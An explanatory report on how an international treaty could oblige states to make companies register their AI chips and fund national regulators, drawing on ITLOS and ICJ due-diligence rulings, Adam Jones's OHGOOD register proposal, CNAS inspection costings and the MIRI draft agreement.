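# Treaty duties to enforce AI chip ownership rules and fund national oversight bodies

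## AI chip ownership rules and how treaties bind private organisations

An AI chip is a processor built mainly to train or run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia's H100, the best-known AI chip, went on sale in 2022 and has since become a unit of measurement. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100. Developers need very large numbers of AI chips to build a leading model, so researchers who study international agreements on AI often start from the hardware. If governments know where the chips are and who owns them, they can begin to check promises about what people do with them.

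A treaty on AI chip ownership would bind states, but companies own most of the chips. Each state that agreed to the treaty (a state party) would have to make the companies, universities and other organisations under its authority register their chips, and pay for a national body able to check the register. States have faced the same problem with chemical plants, nuclear material, banks and airlines, and have drafted quite different rules to deal with it in each case.

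### The chips and who holds them

Any register must define which processors count as AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, borrow the test in US export controls, which depends on a chip's total performance, its performance density (roughly, performance for its size) and whether the seller markets it for data centres. This test excludes most graphics cards for home computers and most ordinary central processors. Scher and Thiergart expect the definition to need updating as the technology changes, so a treaty would need a way to do this without being ratified again.

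Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, counts five families of chips that make up the vast majority of dedicated AI computing power: Nvidia's and AMD's data-centre processors, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, and Huawei's chips. Most of the firms that design these chips pay a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC of Taiwan, to make them. Scher and Thiergart point out that fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips. Those plants depend on scarce equipment, such as the machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. There are tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction of them house AI chips. A regulator would therefore have far fewer sites to check if it started with the chip plants than if it searched for the data centres that use the chips.

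The high price of AI chips also makes ownership easier to check, because large purchases leave invoices, insurance policies and entries in company accounts that a regulator can compare with a register. A leading chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and buyers order them by the thousand. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing capacity in 2026, and Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

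Registration would still be difficult. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world's stock of AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the chips already sold. New chips could be registered as they leave the factory, but registering the existing stock would require self-reporting and investigation. Missing chips are also hard to find because they look like any other computer hardware from a distance and, unlike nuclear material, give off no telltale radiation.

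Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If those five companies cooperated, a world register could cover most of this capacity. But the remaining 29% was more than 4 million H100-equivalents, over twice the roughly 1.7 million that OpenAI, probably the largest user among AI developers, was using at the time. A treaty that exempted smaller owners would therefore leave enough unregistered chips for a very large secret project, if someone could pool them.

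The owner of AI chips holds legal title to them, the operator runs the data centre that houses them, and the renter pays for time on them. OpenAI, for example, has trained models on chips rented from Microsoft, a cloud provider (a company that sells computing time over a network). Microsoft owns those chips and runs the data centres. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A register that listed only owners would record Microsoft's purchase but not OpenAI's use of the chips to train models.

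Companies also change roles as owners and renters of chips. SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory, now rents capacity to Anthropic and to Google, which held the most AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Anthropic, which until recently rented almost all of its capacity, reportedly planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

### What a chip register records

A chip register is an official record of AI chips, their identifiers and their owners. Some designs also record the chips' locations and renters. In Scher and Thiergart's version, chip owners and data-centre operators must tell a central regulator which chips they own and where those chips are. Every sale requires an update with the new owner and location. They rate the idea as highly feasible and think a government could have it ready in under a year, much sooner than most of the technical devices they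 review.

Scher and Thiergart would supplement the paper record with inspections. Inspectors would visit the declared data centres, use each chip's unique identifier to check that the right chips are there, and confirm that a random sample is present. Where routine visits would be too infrequent to catch someone moving chips between visits, Scher and Thiergart would add security cameras and perimeter controls. Their register records who has the chips and where, but determining what the chips are computing takes separate and harder methods.

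From here on, "ownership rules" means the duties to register chips and to report their sale, rental, loss or destruction, which keep such a record accurate. Someone with legal power over the owners has to impose these duties. Under the OHGOOD proposal for a world register of AI chips, national regulators would impose them. An international body can ask Microsoft for a list of its chips, but it normally cannot fine Microsoft for leaving some out.

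### How a treaty reaches a company

Treaties generally bind only their parties, and companies are not parties to treaties of this kind. A cloud provider could therefore legally ignore a chip treaty unless a state had turned the treaty's rules into domestic law.

The clearest judicial account of how treaties bind private organisations concerns deep-sea mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company may mine the seabed beyond national waters ("the Area") only if a state sponsors it. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), explains what the sponsoring state then owes. Treaty rules bind only those subjects of international law that have accepted them, so they take effect for the mining company through domestic law. The Convention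 gives the state a "responsibility to ensure" that the company complies, which the state meets by using its power over entities of its nationality and under its control.

Without a treaty duty to enforce chip ownership rules, a state would owe very little when a private company broke them, because international law does not normally treat a company's conduct as the state's own. A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as ministries and armed forces, but for private conduct only in special cases, such as when it directs or controls that conduct. A state therefore breaks the treaty if its defence ministry hides chips that the treaty requires it to declare, but a cloud company hiding chips on its own initiative does not by itself put the state in breach.

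The Chamber read "to ensure" as making the state responsible only for its own failure to control the company. It found it unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by anyone under its jurisdiction, and just as unsatisfactory to let the state escape responsibility by citing the rule on private conduct. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, reasoned the same way about greenhouse gas emissions in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Some states had argued that they could not be responsible for what private emitters do. The Court replied that the wrongful act is the state's failure to regulate, so the emitters' conduct does not need to be attributed to the state.

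A chip treaty must therefore require each state party to legislate, to supervise the organisations that own chips, and to punish those that break the rules. If the parties merely agree that chips should be registered, a state could let its largest cloud provider ignore the rule without breaching the treaty.

#### Jurisdiction

A state can impose ownership rules only on people and organisations over which it has jurisdiction, meaning legal authority. Territory is the firmest basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate anything on its soil, including a data centre that belongs to a foreign company. It may also make rules for its nationals abroad, including companies, which usually have the nationality of the state where they were incorporated. However, it may not enforce its rules on another state's soil without that state's consent.

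If a company incorporated in state A keeps chips in state B, state A may order the company to report them and fine it at home for refusing, but may not send inspectors into the building in B to count them. State B may send inspectors, and may also require the company to register the chips under its own law. The same chips could therefore end up on two registers, or on none if each state leaves the matter to the other.

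Subsidiaries make this worse, because if the company holds its foreign chips through a subsidiary incorporated in B, the parent legally owns no chips there. Article 139 of the Law of the Sea Convention addresses this problem by covering both entities that have the nationality of a state party and entities that a state party or its nationals "effectively" control. A chip treaty could copy that wording. In a 2025 passage on human rights treaties, the ICJ remarked that whether a state exercises jurisdiction outside its territory depends on the provisions of each treaty, so the drafters of a chip treaty have good reason to state whether its duties apply abroad.

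#### Implementing legislation

Implementing legislation is the domestic law by which a state applies a treaty's rules to people and organisations. Countries differ in how much of it they need. In the Netherlands, a treaty provision can bind people directly once the government has published it, if its content is suited to that. In the United Kingdom, ministers conclude treaties but only Parliament can change the law, so a treaty in force between states has no effect on a company until Parliament legislates. This rule is meant to stop ministers from bypassing Parliament by signing an agreement with a foreign government. In the United States, some treaties operate as domestic law by themselves and others need an act of Congress, a distinction the Supreme Court applied in *Medellín v. Texas* in 2008.

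Almost every country would need implementing legislation for a chip treaty, whatever its constitution. A clause like "each party shall ensure that organisations register their AI chips" does not specify which form a company must file, with whom, by what date, or the fine for not filing. A criminal court ordinarily cannot convict a manager for breaching a clause addressed to governments. A state also cannot defend itself on the ground that its parliament never passed the law, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty.

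### Obligations of result and of conduct

An obligation of result requires a state to bring about a stated outcome, while an obligation of conduct requires it to make adequate efforts towards one, whether or not the outcome follows. According to the ICJ's 2025 opinion, a state breaches an obligation of result if it doesn't bring about the outcome, but breaches an obligation of conduct only if it fails to use the means at its disposal.

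In 2011 the Chamber read "ensure" as an obligation of conduct, a duty "to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost". It found support in the other official languages of the Convention. The French text uses *veiller à* and the Spanish *velar*, which are closer to "watch over" than to "guarantee". A treaty clause such as "Each party shall ensure that every AI chip is registered" may therefore be less absolute than it sounds.

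The ICJ has treated reporting duties differently. In 2025 it classed several duties under the climate treaties as obligations of result: to develop, update and publish national emissions inventories, to communicate information to the other parties, and to register national climate plans. These are probably the closest parallel in the case law to a duty to submit a chip declaration, a state's formal report to a treaty body of the chips that it or its organisations hold. The Court added that a state does not comply by adopting a policy as a mere formality, and that the content of a climate plan matters as well as its delivery. By the same reasoning, a state that submitted its chip declaration on time but left out half its cloud companies would likely be in breach.

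The ICJ has classified similar duties differently. In 2010 it described a duty to adopt and enforce regulatory or administrative measures as one of conduct, but in 2025 it described a duty to adopt national policies and take corresponding measures as one of result. The treaties were worded differently, and the Court said in 2025 that the line between the two types is not "impermeable", that neither is automatically more onerous, and that each provision needs examining on its own terms. The classification would matter less for chip rules than it first seems, because a state that passed no registration law would be in breach either way. The harder case is a state whose law works badly, where the outcome depends on due diligence.

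### Due diligence when a company hides chips

Courts use the standard of due diligence to judge a state's efforts to control private conduct. Suppose a cloud company owns 50,000 AI chips but registers only 40,000 and hides the rest in a second building. The company's state has joined a treaty that obliges members "to ensure" that chips are registered. Whether the state has broken the treaty depends on what it did before and after the company hid the chips. Three rulings are relevant to that question.

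The earliest case began in 2006, when Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on their border river without the notification and consultation that a 1975 treaty required, according to the ICJ's overview of the case. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to cooperate while the mills were being planned, but not its substantive duties to protect the environment. The Court's description of due diligence has been the starting point ever since. A state must adopt appropriate rules, show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement" and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for instance by monitoring them. So a registration law alone is not enough for the 10,000 hidden chips. If the regulator took the company's figures on trust year after year and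 never visited a site, the state has probably failed to exercise due diligence.

A lack of due diligence can be hard to prove. Argentina lost on pollution because the Court saw "no conclusive evidence in the record" that Uruguay had lacked due diligence. Global Issues' *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River* (2010) gives a possible reason for gaps in the evidence. Both countries agreed that phosphorus in the river was already high before construction began, yet the joint river commission's water-quality rules set no maximum for it. A state that complained about hidden chips could face the same problem. It would have a much better chance if the treaty set measurable requirements, such as how often the regulator must inspect or what a declaration must contain, than if it had to show a general lack of care.

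Under the Chamber's 2011 opinion, a state's measures must be "reasonably appropriate" within its own legal system, and the diligence required can change with new scientific or technological knowledge and with the risk of the activity. Mining the seabed, for example, requires more care than prospecting on it. For chips, this suggests closer supervision of a company with 50,000 chips than of a university with 50, and perhaps a duty to adopt better tracking tools once they are practical. The Chamber also held that a sponsoring state fails in its duty if it disregards plausible indications of risk, even while the scientific evidence is still insufficient.

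That last point applies fairly directly here, because states have many ways to notice missing chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists customs records, electricity consumption, suspicious financial transactions and whistleblowers among the methods that could expose undeclared data centres. It also notes a way to evade each method, such as using shell companies to avoid financial tracking. If customs data show that the company imported 50,000 chips and the register shows 40,000, a state's failure to investigate is hard to defend. If the company forged its import papers, passed the state's scheduled inspections and faced prosecution once the truth came out, the state has most likely complied even though the chips were hidden, which is a drawback of an obligation of conduct.

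In the 2011 opinion, the Chamber also identified "direct obligations" of the state itself, separate from its duty to ensure that companies comply. One was a duty to assist the international authority that oversees seabed mining. A chip treaty could similarly make admitting foreign inspectors a direct obligation. A state that barred them would then be responsible for the refusal, even if it had supervised the company carefully.

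Under the ICJ's 2025 opinion, due diligence requires a national system with legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, together with enough vigilance to make the system work. The inquiry into the hidden chips would therefore extend to the regulator. A state whose regulator had a good statute but no inspectors would have difficulty meeting this standard, though the Court did not set a required level of staff or funding. Under the opinion, a state can also be responsible for a breach that caused no damage, so the other parties would not have to show that anyone trained a dangerous model on the 10,000 chips. The state would still have to register the chips, because a breach does not end the duty.

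It is uncertain how much weight a future court would give these rulings. *Pulp Mills* was a binding judgment, but only between Argentina and Uruguay. The other two are advisory opinions, which do not bind states, although the law firm Slaughter and May says they have "highly persuasive authority" and expects the 2025 opinion to be especially influential because all fifteen judges adopted it. All three rulings also concern the environment, where customary law already obliges states to prevent significant harm. No comparable customary duty exists for computer hardware, so a chip treaty would have to create the duty in its own text. The treaty should also say how strict the duty is. The ICJ called the standard for climate change "stringent" largely because the science had put the risk beyond dispute, and there is no such agreement about how dangerous advanced AI is.

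The rulings also disagree on whether poor states owe as much care as rich ones. In *Deep Seabed Mining*, Poisel reads the 2011 opinion as setting the highest standard of diligence for every sponsoring state, whatever its finances. The ICJ in 2025 made a state's capabilities a key factor, and accepted that a state without the resources to obtain and act on scientific information may still be diligent even if it fails to take preventive measures. Suppose the company's second building stands in a small country whose regulator has two employees. That country would owe the same care as the United States under the 2011 approach, but less under the 2025 one. The lower standard seems fairer, but it also gives a company with something to hide a reason to put its chips there. Chip smuggling is already a problem for states that run export controls, and a standard that varies with capability could draw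 chips to the countries with the weakest regulators. If a treaty adopts the ICJ's approach, it will need some other remedy for weak regulators, such as paying to strengthen them or restricting the supply of chips to places that cannot supervise them.

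## A proposed world register of AI chips with national regulators

Adam Jones set out the treaty duty most directly in a blog post, *OHGOOD: A coordination body for compute governance*, which LessWrong's *Compute Governance* index dates to 4 May 2024. OHGOOD stands for Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip). Jones's proposed treaty would require each state to make organisations in its jurisdiction follow the ownership rules, to enforce those rules, and to give the national body in charge of them adequate resources. An international non-profit would keep the register.

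### Shavit's chip-owner directory

Jones drew on a directory of chip owners that Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed as part of a system for governments to verify rules on training large AI models. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would pick chips at random and compare their snapshots with the records. This check works only if the inspectors know about every chip, because a developer could otherwise train a forbidden model on secret chips and show the inspectors the rest.

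To build the directory, a consortium of governments would monitor the production lines at advanced chip plants and follow the silicon to the firms that cut and package it. If anything went missing on the way, the most recent holder would be responsible. Once a chip reached its final owner, the consortium would record its unique identifier under that owner's name and update the entry if the owner resold or damaged the chip. Inspectors could check the directory during random visits. If an owner reported losing or destroying a large number of chips, the consortium could investigate whether the owner was lying. Shavit would exempt individual buyers as long as they held only a small fraction of the chips.

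Jones proposed only a register, and specified who would report each change and who would punish anyone who failed to do so.

### One chip's entry in the register

Suppose a manufacturer makes a chip that sells for $40,000. It gives the chip an identifier and sends the identifier to the register. Jones wants identifiers that are hard to remove, hard to forge and readable by software. Ordinary serial numbers would do at first. A stronger version would store a secret cryptographic key in a protected part of the chip, which could then sign messages in a way no other chip could. A separate security chip costs under a dollar, but Jones notes that the key must be on the same piece of silicon as the processor, because someone could swap a separate part. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats the cost-effective marking of chips as an open question, so the real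 cost may be well above a dollar.

A cloud company then buys the chip. The buyer must confirm the sale, since otherwise a seller could report a fake sale to remove the chip from its own account. Jones would prefer both sides to confirm, which would reduce mistakes and could make the seller liable for a false report. Jones also suggests a seven-day limit for reporting a sale. Each company would go through an identity check, probably once, when it opened its account. It would also have to declare its true owners, so nobody could hide behind a shell company (a firm that exists mainly on paper).

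Buyer confirmation guards against dishonest sellers, but in chip smuggling the buyer is usually the one lying. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes one such case. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address, and rented data-centre space to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect. Some weeks later the chips went to China. Under Jones's rules, the shell company would have confirmed the purchase. Only the declaration of true owners could have exposed it, and only if someone had checked the declaration. Investigators can take years to expose a shell company, while setting one up takes hours or days and a few thousand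 dollars.

The same CNAS paper proposes a reporting rule for the United States that is lighter than Jones's. It would cover only transactions of more than 100 chips that involve a foreign place or company, and whoever starts one would have a month to report it.

Next, the cloud company rents the chip to an AI developer. Under Jones's proposal, the company would report the rental within seven days of its start and add the end date once known. Many customers rent by the hour, so the renter could authorise the cloud company to post rentals to the renter's account automatically. Reporting rentals would cover renters, whom a register of owners alone would miss. However, a customer could rent thousands of chips for five days and finish before the report was due, so the register would be more useful for investigating a rental afterwards than for intervening during it. *Toward a Global Regime for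 Compute Governance* (2025) would also add a declared end use to each entry and have certified third parties audit large data centres to check the declarations.

Finally, the owner reports that the chip is destroyed, damaged beyond use, lost or stolen. Jones expects few reports covering large numbers of chips, because owners look after expensive hardware and usually sell it when they upgrade. The exceptions are very security-conscious users such as intelligence agencies, which shred or burn anything with memory in it. A report covering many chips might lead to an in-depth investigation, but for smaller reports the register would depend on the owner's word. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is stricter and counts broken chips as working until the treaty body has arranged certification of their destruction.

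#### Low-risk owners

Jones would exempt a chip from tracking once it passed to a low-risk owner, such as someone who buys a graphics card to play games. The exemption would depend on the type of chip, the number bought and facts about the buyer. Unusual payment methods, a vague identity or recent bulk purchases of memory and server motherboards would count against it. The register would still include the sale, with a detail such as the shop's order number, so that an investigator could trace the chip if it was later found at an AI company. Auditors would check retailers that sell many exempt chips. An AI company that bought a chip from an exempt owner would have to put it back on the register.

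A buyer could abuse this exemption by purchasing chips in small lots and using them together. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggests this would be difficult. Training a model across many sites is less efficient than using one cluster, so it takes more chips, and these are hard to acquire undetected when a register tracks a large fraction of the world's supply. The exemption is therefore safe only while exempt chips remain a small share of the total. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) attaches the same condition to its suggested exemption for purchases of eight chips or fewer.

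#### Chips already in use

Chips sold before the scheme began would have missed its first step. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a "census" of existing chips, using chip makers' records and any government registries. It expects high coverage to be fairly easy to achieve, because the few companies that hold most of the chips already keep records for export controls. Perfect coverage would be much harder, partly because a government may be able to press companies under its jurisdiction to falsify their records. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on national regulators, since they answer to the same governments.

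### What the national regulator would do

Jones gives the national regulator the main goal of keeping the register accurate and up to date. It would investigate missing or wrong entries, prosecute offences, and help the international non-profit carry out inspections. It could be part of a wider AI regulator. Penalties would depend on the company's resources and on whether it made a mistake or deliberately evaded the rules. A small firm might get a warning letter, while a large multinational that wilfully ignored the rules could face a major fine or criminal charges.

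The treaty would oblige states to give this regulator proper resources, because it would have to supervise some of the most powerful companies in the world. But Jones does not specify how much money the regulator needs, where it should come from or how to judge whether it is adequate. A government could appoint three officials and claim that this was enough, and the other parties would have no agreed standard for disputing the claim.

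The 2023 CNAS paper offers a starting point, since it costs a similar scheme for US-controlled chips abroad. Officials would select chips from a register at random and require the owners to produce them, most cheaply by posting them to a US government office. If *S* is the number of chips on the register, *N* the smallest number of missing chips worth detecting, and *p* the desired confidence, the number of inspections is

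ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*).

If 10,000 of a million chips are missing, inspectors need to check 229 at random for a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Doing this every six months takes about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one chip in 2,000. CNAS estimated that a programme able to inspect 30,000 chips a year would cost $10–12 million annually, mostly for 33 staff. A pilot might cost under $1 million. With 15 million chips and still 10,000 missing, inspectors would need about 6,900 inspections a year, well within the programme's capacity. Random inspection therefore looks cheap compared with the value of the chips.

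However, the sampling can only detect registered chips that have gone missing. The cloud company that registered 40,000 of its 50,000 chips would pass every inspection, because officials would only ask for the 40,000. Registering chips at the factory helps with new ones, since each stays in the name of its last confirmed holder, who must be able to produce it. To catch unregistered older chips and false declarations of ownership, the regulator needs investigators who can compare the register with customs data and company accounts, and $12 million doesn't cover them.

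Those investigators would also face well-funded opponents. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases. The US agency responsible had $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. The paper argues that fines could repay a larger budget. That might work in a country with many large chip owners, but a small country could need a capable regulator for years before it fined anyone. A regulator funded by fines would also lose income as compliance improved.

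### Restrictions and deposits as alternatives to a treaty

Jones expects the treaty to work partly through peer pressure at meetings of the parties and dispute procedures. Jones compares it with the nuclear treaty under which states account for fissionable material. The proposal also includes two other incentives that do not depend on every government honouring a treaty.

One way to enforce the register is to restrict the supply of chips. The register's operators could label organisations with poor records, or countries with lax registration laws, as high risk, and transfers to them would get extra scrutiny. Organisations that repeatedly broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips worldwide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a register that could start with reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and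 Meta). In the last phase of the plan, the countries that control the supply would withhold state-of-the-art chips from states outside an international AI agency.

Such restrictions would put more pressure on a reluctant government than criticism at a meeting. They would also make it harder for companies to move their chips to the country with the weakest regulator, because that country would struggle to import any. But they only work if the main suppliers cooperate, and China's Huawei might not. The 2025 paper also concedes that states without access may resent the divide as unfair, as some do under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and that a ban gives them a reason to smuggle chips.

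The other incentive is a refundable deposit. The manufacturer would pay, say, 5% of the chip's price when it made the chip, and whoever owned the chip later would get it back in five equal yearly payments. On a $40,000 chip, the deposit would be $2,000, returned at $400 a year. If random checks found inaccurate entries, the owner would lose part of the deposit. If nobody claimed a payment, the authorities would know to ask the last recorded owner where the chip was.

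A batch of 100,000 chips would require a $200 million deposit, released at $40 million a year. The manufacturer would presumably add the deposit to its price, so the buyer would bear the cost of waiting for the money to be released. At 5% interest, that cost is about $268 a chip, or 0.7% of the price. Large companies would hardly notice, but Jones worries that the extra capital could discourage start-ups.

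The deposit is probably too small to deter a smuggler. On the 2,400 chips that went through Malaysia, it would have been $4.8 million, or 4% of what the buyer paid, and the amount at risk shrinks every year. It would be more useful for detecting missing chips, provided that owners had to prove they still held the chip before each payment. Otherwise the shell company could keep collecting the money. The deposits could also help to pay for regulators. In the first year, 5% interest on $200 million would be $10 million, close to the annual cost of the inspection programme that CNAS described.

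Jones thinks a deposit would be easier to set up than a treaty because it needs agreement at only one stage of the supply chain. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied a possible US chip register in 2024, similarly found that registration at manufacture would need the cooperation of only two or three American vendors. Reporting of later sales between foreign companies would require a drastic expansion of US rules on foreign-made products, and allies would probably object. So a few governments could begin with factory registration and deposits, but to follow the chips after the first sale, they would need other states to pass and enforce their own laws.

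### Who may see the register

Jones would make the whole register public by default. This would make dangerous uses of chips harder to hide, let outside researchers study who has computing power, and build public trust. The operator also wouldn't have to keep the data secret. As precedents, Jones cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which publishes the locations of nuclear reactors, and the body that allocates internet addresses, which publishes its allocations, including military ones.

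The comparison with reactors is weaker than it looks because a $40,000 chip is much easier to hide or steal than a nuclear power station. Jones accepts that someone could combine the register with ship or aircraft tracking to work out when a valuable shipment was moving, and suggests delaying publication or removing the most sensitive details. Governments would be even more reluctant to publish the locations of secure sites. A state that saw from the register that a rival was far ahead might also rush to catch up.

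Companies would also object that a public rental entry could tell competitors that a developer had just rented 50,000 chips and was probably about to train a large model. Keeping entries secret would not remove the problem entirely. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that when companies must report sensitive information, even one staff member who moves from the regulator to a competitor can do commercial or security damage. It also raises the question of how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse a chip register. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers the charge of surveillance by comparing chip rules with US rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies that handle these drugs must register and submit to inspections. The comparison fits chip makers and cloud companies well, and Jones's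 exemption for low-risk owners would keep most private buyers out of the register.

Jones also lists three narrower options:

- Each state sees only the entries for chips on its own territory. Jones regards this as the minimum, since a state could pass a law to demand the information anyway.
- Every state that has joined the treaty sees the whole register, through a body that it names, such as a national AI safety institute.
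- Approved organisations outside government apply for access for a stated purpose, much as researchers apply to use census or health records.

If states could see only their own entries, they would have to rely on the international non-profit to tell them whether the other parties were enforcing the rules. Sharing the whole register among the treaty's parties would let them check each other without making the chips' locations public, where competitors and thieves could find them. It would still expose each state's holdings to its rivals, which may be the hardest part for governments to accept.

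## Draft AI agreements that require states to declare chips

Jones proposed only a register, but other researchers have written treaty articles or staged plans under which governments would declare their chips to one another. These researchers want to stop or control the training of dangerous AI models, and they treat declaring chips as a step towards that.

The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, published in November 2025 and later revised. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The parties would require approval for training runs above 10²² floating-point operations (arithmetic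 steps) and ban runs above 10²⁴. Some existing models exceed the higher limit, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times that amount to train. The drafters think the halt might have to last for decades.

A government can't enforce limits on training without knowing where the chips are, so the draft includes detailed duties to find and declare them. Those duties would also work in a less restrictive treaty, and they can be judged separately from the ban.

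### Which chips a state must declare

The MIRI draft applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if connections faster than 25 gigabits per second link them, or if they work on a task together. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

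The threshold of 16 H100s comes from the training limits. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the threshold could therefore train a small model, but could not easily train a banned one.

A lower threshold would be safer but harder to enforce. The drafters expect governments to find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They still accept that the threshold might have to drop to eight chips.

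Better algorithms would also require a lower threshold. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 16 chips could do in two years what 144 can do today. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by banning much of the research behind it. A treaty that only required registration would have no such ban, so its threshold would become outdated sooner. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change the threshold immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's Executive Council approved it. A chip treaty could adopt this procedure without the research ban.

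The definition is less suited to ownership rules because it depends mostly on where chips are and how they are connected. Suppose a company owns 1,000 chips but keeps ten at each of 100 unconnected sites. It is unclear from the wording whether the company has a covered cluster. The draft forbids states from splitting up clusters to avoid declaring them, but this company may never have had a cluster to split. A treaty on ownership would need a second threshold, based on the total number of chips one owner holds.

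### What the state declares, and when

Consider again the cloud company with 50,000 chips in two buildings. Under Article V of the MIRI draft, its state would have to:

- ensure that both buildings are facilities declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's international staff
- locate and inventory all covered clusters, and move them into declared facilities where necessary, within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force
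- submit a register within the same 120 days, and an updated one at least every 90 days
- give 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips, at home or abroad.

The technical body would have to approve each move in advance, and inspectors could watch. The paragraph makes an exception for emergencies but sets no minimum number of chips, so read literally it would make a company wait two weeks to send one faulty chip back to the manufacturer. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the same text, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires only that inspectors have the opportunity to observe the transfer. That would be enough for a treaty meant to track where chips are without restricting what owners do with them.

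The register would list each cluster's chips by location, type, quantity and connections, with serial numbers or other identifiers where available. Owners could keep their chips, although those with small clusters might have to move them into a larger monitored data centre and use them remotely. The register would not have to name the owner or the renter, so the required entries could stay the same if the cloud company sold its second building and everything in it to a competitor. Article VI requires the technical body to authorise and track sales, but nothing links those records to the register. Anyone adapting Article V for ownership rules would need to add the owner's name, and probably the renter's.

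#### A deadline that the drafters do not expect states to meet

Article V contains both obligations of conduct and obligations of result, which courts distinguish. The duty to "ensure" that clusters sit in declared facilities resembles the seabed mining duty, which the ITLOS chamber read as an obligation of conduct. The duty to submit a register looks like an obligation of result, since the state either files it or does not. The duty to locate and inventory "all" covered clusters within 120 days also looks like one, which is a problem for the draft.

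An appendix on finding existing chips has a slower timetable. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and those between 16 and 100 by the second year. Owners of every covered cluster would have to report much sooner, but authorities would need the extra time to find those who had not. On this schedule, many states would be in breach of Article V on day 121, including some that had taken every reasonable step.

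Some owners would have a strong reason not to report their chips, because they would be admitting to possession of smuggled goods. The MIRI draft estimates that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The appendix suggests that governments could buy chips from owners or offer them cheap electricity in monitored facilities, but it doesn't propose an amnesty.

The commentary on Article V considers staggered deadlines, with the largest data centres first, but warns that they would give states more opportunities to hide chips. This concern is fair for large clusters, which a government could declare within days, but weaker for a university's 20 chips. A treaty could keep the strict deadline for passing a law and filing what owners report, and require only diligent efforts to find small clusters that nobody reported.

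The two versions also word the chip duties differently. Treaty drafters normally use "shall" to mark a binding duty, and the version on the book's website says that each party "shall ensure" and "shall submit". Article V of the MIRI draft says that each party "ensures" and that parties "submit", although Article IV says that each party "shall report" large training runs. A government that missed its chip deadline could argue in court that the drafters deliberately chose weaker words for chips.

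### Who does the work at home

Article IX requires each party to create or empower a domestic agency. The agency must keep in touch with researchers in sensitive fields, penalise those who do restricted research, and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. The penalties must be proportionate and strong enough to deter, and each party must change its statutes where necessary to allow them.

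None of this covers a company that hides chips. Restricted research means work such as improving the training of general-purpose models or designing more efficient chips. The cloud company that conceals 10,000 chips in its second building has done no such research, so Article IX would not require the state to have a penalty for it. Article V mentions "domestic authorities" but does not require a state to name one, give it powers or punish false reports. In the appendix, owners report to these authorities, who would check the reports against manufacturers' sales records, inspect buildings, interview technicians and run sting operations against smugglers. But the appendix does not require any state to give them the power to do this.

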